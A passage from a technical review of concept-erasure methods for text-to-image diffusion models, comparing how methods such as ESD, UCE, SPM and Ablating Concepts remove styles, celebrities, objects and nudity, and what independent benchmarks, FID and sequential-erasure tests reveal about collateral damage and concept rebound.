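The unconditional term provides nearly all the resistance to TINA+ but also causes most of the damage, which the preservation term then repairs. Resistance also depends on which weights are trained. When the full loss was used to train only W_K and W_V, the weights that Push-Pull trains, TINA+ still succeeded 46% of the time. VisualErase trains all the attention layers to erase styles and celebrities.

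For Taylor Swift, TINA+ succeeded in 94% of cases after STEREO and in 6% after VisualErase. For nudity, the rate fell from 42.4% in the original model to zero, although the edited model sometimes drew a blur over the body instead of clothes.

How much the critique matters in practice depends on the threat. A user who inverts a picture of Taylor Swift already has one, so TINA+ is better evidence of what the network retains than of what an ordinary user could obtain. The critique matters more for claims that the knowledge is gone. The evaluation also covers one style and one celebrity, and it measures preservation only on COCO captions. It does not test whether removing Van Gogh also damages Monet's style, as it often did in earlier work.

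### From predicted noise to predicted velocity

FLUX, a family of image generators from the company Black Forest Labs, doesn't predict noise. It mixes image and noise along a straight line,

z_t = (1 − t)·z_0 + t·ε

where t runs from 0 for the clean latent to 1 for pure noise. The network predicts the velocity v = ε − z_0, the direction from the image to the noise, and generation follows it backwards. The alignment objective keeps its form:

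‖v_θ(z_t, c*, t) − v_θ′(z_t, c, t)‖²

However, aligning velocities instead of noise predictions changes how much each step contributes to the loss. Rearranging the mixing formula gives ε = z_t + (1 − t)·v for the noise and z_0 = z_t − t·v for the clean latent. Both networks receive the same z_t, so at t = 0.9 a velocity difference of 1 corresponds to a difference of 0.1 in the noise and 0.9 in the clean estimate. After squaring, the noise loss at that step is a hundredth of the velocity loss. Unless a developer reweights the steps, aligning velocities puts much more emphasis than aligning noise predictions does on the noisy steps that determine the layout, where ANT and GRACE are most cautious.

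Kumari and colleagues derived the squared difference from denoising steps that each add random noise of fixed variance. The standard sampler for a flow model adds no noise, so the derivation doesn't carry over directly. Matching the velocities exactly would still make the erased prompt follow the anchor's path. The target in VisualErase also has a simple counterpart for flow models, v = (z_t − z_ref)/t.

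The architecture is a bigger obstacle than the formula. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) points out that methods built around cross-attention don't fit these newer transformers, in which text and image tokens share joint attention layers, so researchers have to make the edit elsewhere. Gong and colleagues put GRACE's adapters into the joint attention layers of FLUX. For Z-Image, another recent transformer, Push-Pull trains the layer that passes the encoded prompt into the network, but the only evidence given for this result is sample images.

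*Z-Erase* (2026), a method for transformers of the same type as Z-Image, adjusts the weight on the preservation loss during training. If an update noticeably raises this loss, the weight increases for the next update. Otherwise, the weight decreases so that erasure can proceed faster. Tracking the change in the loss requires far less computation than comparing the gradients of the two objectives.

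There are still few results on FLUX. Detectors found Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse in 1% of pictures after erasure with Push-Pull, 33% with UCE and none with ESD. CMMD was 240 for Push-Pull, 268 for UCE and 1,512 for ESD, so ESD erased the concepts completely but severely damaged other images.

GRACE was less effective at erasing nudity on newer models. It reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 62.7% to zero on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 31.6% to 10.7% on SDXL and from 30.0% to 12.6% on FLUX.1-schnell. MACE left 15.5% on FLUX.1-schnell, and ESD left 22.9%. FLUX.1-schnell generates a picture in four steps or fewer, which limits the choice of when to intervene.

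## Independent tests of what erasure damages and what it leaves behind

Most of the results so far come from researchers who chose the tests for their own methods. Four benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 provide a more independent check, because their creators had little or no part in designing the methods tested. All four include Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), so it serves as a common reference point for the anchor-based methods.

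### Red cars, vehicles and wooden birds

A developer who erases "car" presumably wants "small red car" to stop producing cars too. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether it does, using a benchmark named SEE. The benchmark takes 79 everyday objects from COCO and optionally adds one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials, which gives 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car". With four pictures per prompt, each model produced 20,224 pictures. CLIP and three models that answer questions about images were used to classify the pictures. All four gave similar results, so the figures here are from CLIP.

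The benchmark covers six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, SPM, MACE, UCE, RECE and AdvUnlearn. UCE and RECE compute new weights by formula, and AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder with adversarial prompts.

| Model | Erased object still drawn | Other objects drawn | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
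| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

In SEE, even the best method left the erased object in almost a quarter of the images, mostly when the prompt was a longer description. In one example, all the methods blocked "a bird" but still produced a bird for "a red bird". ESD trains on the concept's name alone, which may be why added adjectives weaken the erasure. Ablating Concepts trains on 200 varied captions and might do better, but SEE does not include it.

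Erasure did the most damage to objects close to the erased one, in line with the locality that Bui and colleagues found on NetFive. After SPM erased "cup", recognition of wine glasses fell from 91.2% to 41.5%. Even UCE, the least damaging method, reduced it to 47.4%.

The average damage is harder to trust than the pattern of damage by distance. SPM keeps only 53% of the other objects here, whereas Liu and colleagues found that it kept 98.6% of the other CIFAR-10 classes. Longer prompts alone can't explain the gap, because the unedited model scored 92% on the same prompts.

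Saha and colleagues also erased categories by name, such as "vehicle" or "food", and then prompted the edited models for members of each category. In seven of the eleven categories, according to the paper's table (eight according to its text), the models still drew the members more than 80% of the time after erasure by any of the six methods. For vehicles, the rate was 94.0% after ESD and 94.8% after SPM, compared with 95.7% before any edit. The rate fell furthest for kitchen items and small indoor objects, to around 60%.

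Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the developer wanted. ESD's objective changes the prediction for the word "vehicle" and doesn't include bicycles, so a developer who wants bicycles gone has to list them. This is a more serious problem for a category like violence, whose members nobody can list in full.

The last column of the table shows how often an attribute of the erased object appeared on the other object in two-object prompts such as "a blue couch and a potted plant". This happened 35.0% of the time in the unedited model, and erasure raised the rate by 17 to 26 percentage points. In another example, the edited model removed a wooden bench and drew a wooden bird. The network's attention to the word "wooden" had moved from the bench to the bird.

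Colour and material usually leak more than size when leakage is measured as the increase over the unedited model. With SPM, the rate at which the attribute appeared on the wrong object rose by 17.9 points for size, 29.5 for colour and 30.1 for material. Saha and colleagues report that size leaks the most, but the unedited model already put the size on the wrong object 55.3% of the time.

A named anchor might reduce this leakage, because the model could apply "blue" to a chair drawn in place of the couch. SEE can't settle the question because it leaves out Ablating Concepts and Selective Amnesia, and SPM normally uses an empty prompt as its anchor.

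Saha and colleagues found that erasing all 64 versions of an object one after another removed it more thoroughly than erasing them all at once. But they measured only the erased object in this experiment. Lee and colleagues found that sequential erasure does more damage to other concepts, so the more thorough removal may come with severe damage to the rest of what the model can generate.

### Ablating Concepts and Selective Amnesia beside ESD

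The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark of Moon and colleagues compares the two anchor-based methods with ESD. It covers ten celebrities, ten cartoon and game characters, ten artists' styles and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing images). A language model wrote about 10,000 prompts for each concept, including one describing Pikachu in a medieval knight's armour.

To measure damage, the benchmark takes the 100 dictionary words that CLIP places closest to each erased concept and generates ten pictures for each word. The table shows how often the erased concept still appeared and how often the pictures correctly depicted what the nearby words name.

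| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ESD | Ablating Concepts | Selective Amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities: still present | 62.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Characters: still present | 68.3% | 4.7% | 33.0% | 16.3% |
| Styles: still present | 63.8% | 9.8% | 41.3% | 19.9% |
| Unsafe content: still present | 64.7% | 34.3% | 43.8% | 32.7% |
| Celebrities: nearby words | 48.2% | 20.4% | 42.9% | 9.9% |
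| Characters: nearby words | 57.8% | 32.9% | 55.2% | 19.9% |
| Styles: nearby words | 69.8% | 38.4% | 67.6% | 12.7% |
| Unsafe content: nearby words | 60.9% | 12.4% | 45.3% | 9.7% |

For celebrities, Ablating Concepts is better than ESD at both removing the target concept and preserving others. For characters and styles, it preserves nearly all other concepts, but the target still appears in a third or more of the images.

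The settings probably explain much of that difference. Moon and colleagues raised the learning rate and trained for 400 steps on celebrities, with "middle aged man" or "middle aged woman" as the anchor. For characters, the anchor was "animated character", a prompt for which the original model may sometimes generate Mickey Mouse. George and colleagues used the same method with their own settings and removed characters 97% of the time.

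The detector for characters and styles is another source of error. This vision-language model recognised about 83% of the pictures that showed the concept, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher than those in the table.

Another test measured how much of the rest of the prompt an edited model still draws. If the prompt describes Sonic wearing sunglasses on a rock, the model should still draw the sunglasses and the rock. Ablating Concepts did this best of the seven methods, drawing 60.1% of the other items, compared with 54.8% for ESD and 50.8% for Selective Amnesia. The original model drew only 56.4%, perhaps because it also had to fit the character into the image. This supports the argument that an anchor keeps prompts usable, although Selective Amnesia also uses an anchor and had the lowest score of the three.

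Ablating Concepts was less effective when a language model translated the celebrity prompts into five European languages. The celebrity appeared in 12.8% of the pictures, up from 2.2% with the English prompts. ESD's rate hardly changed, at 7.1%.

### A small world with exact labels

Judging whether a picture is "in the style of Monet" is difficult even for a trained classifier. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, avoided this problem by building a dataset in which every picture has a known style and object. They took photographs of 20 kinds of object and used a commercial service to render each one in 60 styles. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures and trained a classifier, which identified the style correctly in 98.8% of the fine-tuned model's pictures.

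The researchers used nine methods to erase each of 50 styles and 20 objects in turn. Some of them had designed SalUn, one of the nine, but none had designed any of the three methods below. They left out Selective Amnesia because it takes too much computing power.

| | ESD | Ablating Concepts | SPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased style no longer recognised | 98.6% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Other styles recognised | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.4% |
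| Objects recognised after erasing a style | 94.0% | 92.7% | 84.3% |
| Erased object no longer recognised | 92.2% | 46.7% | 71.3% |
| Other objects recognised | 55.8% | 90.1% | 90.8% |
| Styles recognised after erasing an object | 44.2% | 82.0% | 81.7% |

The trade-off resembles the one in the previous benchmark. ESD nearly always removes the concept, but after erasing an object it loses almost half of the other objects and more than half of the styles. The anchor-based methods keep most of both but often fail to erase the concept.

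Two details of the set-up put the methods at a disadvantage. Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained only ESD's cross-attention layers, a setting its designers recommend for styles but not for objects. They also describe the anchor prompts for Ablating Concepts as simple descriptions of the concept to be erased. If this is literally accurate, the anchor was a near-synonym of the concept, and near-synonym anchors erased least in Bui and colleagues' experiments.

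After erasing an object, ESD mostly produced pictures that looked like waves or foliage, and the classifier labelled them "sea" or "trees". One would expect this from an objective that only pushes away from a concept.

A harder task was to erase one combination, such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh, while keeping other dogs and other Van Goghs. Over 50 such combinations, the share of retained pictures that the classifier still recognised was as follows:

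| Prompts | ESD | Ablating Concepts | SPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same style, other objects | 4.9% | 10.1% | 41.3% |
| Same object, other styles | 14.7% | 56.4% | 36.3% |
| Neither in common | 84.4% | 81.5% | 67.8% |

Anyone who checked only unrelated prompts would prefer ESD, although it had destroyed nearly everything that shared a style with the erased combination.

All these retention scores come from the dataset's own styles and objects. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) argues that researchers should also test concepts from outside the dataset, because a model can still generate the benchmark's 20 objects after losing the ability to generate others.

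### Why a good FID can hide the damage

In Moon and colleagues' benchmark, methods that do very different amounts of damage have nearly the same FID on COCO captions. When celebrities were erased, the average FID was 14.0 with ESD and 13.9 with Ablating Concepts, although ESD drew fewer than half as many of the nearby words correctly.

One reason is that few COCO captions come close to the erased concept, so the damage is diluted. Suppose that 30 of 30,000 captions involve a damaged concept, and that the damage shifts one feature by five standard deviations in those pictures only. Over the whole set, the feature's average moves by 0.005 and its standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.012. The one-feature formula from the first section then gives an FID of about 0.0002 between the old and new pictures, compared with 25 for the 30 damaged pictures alone.

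FID also compares two collections of pictures without checking whether each picture matches its prompt. If an edited model swapped its pictures of lemons and bananas, the collection and the score would stay the same.

When the reference set consists of real photographs, an edit can improve FID. After MACE erased Mickey Mouse, FID fell from 13.20 to 12.82 (lower is better), but the share of correct pictures for "minnie mouse" fell from nine out of ten to none.

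Using the original model's pictures as the reference solves only the last of these problems. After Mickey Mouse was erased, Ablating Concepts scored 3.4 by that measure and UCE scored 3.8. These scores suggest about equally mild edits, but Minnie Mouse appeared in nine out of ten pictures after Ablating Concepts and in none after UCE. Ten pictures are a small sample, though a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

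FID is still useful for detecting general harm of the kind Selective Amnesia caused, and researchers still rely on it. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) measures preservation on COCO captions with FID, CLIP score and LPIPS (a measure of visual difference), though it also runs the tests from *UnlearnCanvas*.

### Recognisable but worse

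Counting how often a classifier recognises a neighbouring concept can also miss damage. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of more than 100 concepts, grouped by their relation to the erased one. The groups include similar-looking objects, artists with similar styles, members of the same category and natural pairs such as the sun and the moon. They tested ESD, UCE, MACE, AdvUnlearn and Receler, which trains adapters with ESD's objective. They used an empty prompt as the anchor for methods that needed one.

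UCE appears to do little damage to similar objects when measured only by recognition. CLIP recognised these objects in 82.7% of UCE's images, compared with 85.0% for the original model and 65.9% for ESD. Recognition of similar artists fell more, from 69.0% with the original model to 61.0% with UCE and 40.3% with ESD.

Picture quality fell more than recognisability. Amara and colleagues used a model trained on human ratings to score how free pictures were from visible flaws. After UCE erased "cat", the score for related concepts fell from 87.7 to 72.4, and the pictures had faults such as misplaced body parts. Eleven people also compared 50 pairs of pictures of unerased concepts, and they preferred the original model's pictures to UCE's for overall quality and for having fewer distortions.

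Amara and colleagues then tried two remedies, one of which was a named anchor ("Post-Impressionism" for Van Gogh and "Internet meme" for Grumpy Cat). Neighbouring concepts still came out badly, and the team concluded that anchors do not consistently help. The evidence for this is thin because it consists of sample images for two concepts. "Internet meme" is also a vague description of what a picture should look like, whereas "cat" had worked for Kumari and colleagues.

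The other remedy was to add neighbours such as tigers and panthers to the retained concepts when erasing "cat". Pictures of the neighbours improved but did not fully recover, and cats began to reappear as the list grew. SELECT's retention sets did not weaken erasure in this way, but SELECT also changed the anchor.

### Does the concept stay erased?

Erasure changes what a prompt produces, which is not the same as removing what the model learned. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey by Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), distinguishes erasure, which suppresses a concept, from machine unlearning in the strict sense, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data. Kumari and colleagues acknowledged from the start that anyone with the weights could retrain the model to produce an erased concept.

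An experiment in *UnlearnCanvas* shows that concepts can also return when nobody is trying to recover them. Zhang, Fan and colleagues erased six styles one after another with eight methods, including Ablating Concepts and SPM, and checked the earlier styles after each round. With Ablating Concepts, a classifier recognised the second style in 24% of pictures just after it was erased and in 56% after four more styles were erased. With ESD, recognition of the first style rose from 0% to 25% over the full sequence.

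SPM, which trains a separate module for each concept, showed less of this rebound. Recognition of the first style it erased rose from 41% after the second erasure to 52% after the sixth, while recognition of the second stayed between 37% and 42%.

Some methods showed no rebound because they had damaged the model more broadly. With UCE, none of the six erased styles returned, but by the end the classifier recognised only 11% of what the model should have retained, compared with 13% for ESD, 51% for SPM and 61% for Ablating Concepts.

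Zhang, Fan and colleagues infer that the model retains knowledge of the erased styles and that later training can reactivate it. The result comes from a single sequence of six styles, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The later training was meant to erase other things, so the result also doesn't show how quickly a concept would return if someone trained the model on pictures of it.

### When the provider keeps the weights

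Defenders of erasure can reply that permanence matters little for an online service. Users who can only type prompts cannot retrain the model, so an edit that stops ordinary prompts from producing the erased concept meets most of the provider's needs. Xie and colleagues add that providers already filter their output, but users can get around filters. An edited model would give the provider a second safeguard.

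Ablating Concepts and Selective Amnesia nearly always removed celebrities in tests by Moon and colleagues, though results varied by person. Ablating Concepts left Brad Pitt in 5.1% of pictures and Ariana Grande in 0.1%. At its average rate, a million requests for celebrities would still produce about 22,000 recognisable pictures, compared with 628,000 without erasure.

Support is weaker for characters and styles, where ESD stops most ordinary prompts but the anchor-based methods, with this benchmark's settings, do not. It is weakest for unsafe content, which still appeared in 27.2% of pictures with Receler, the best of the seven methods. The prompts were ordinary descriptions, not attacks, although each model had to erase all three kinds of unsafe content at once. In SEE, the plain descriptions, such as "red bird", also got past every method tested.

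A provider that keeps the weights will also continue to update them. If later erasures can bring back concepts erased earlier, the provider has to retest every erased concept after each update. Researchers still don't agree on which tests to repeat, as SPM's conflicting scores show. *eval-unlearn* (2026) offers a single reproducible framework for comparing methods.

The reply does not apply to models that anyone can download, because their users also have the weights. Stable Diffusion, on which researchers ran all four benchmarks, is one of these models.
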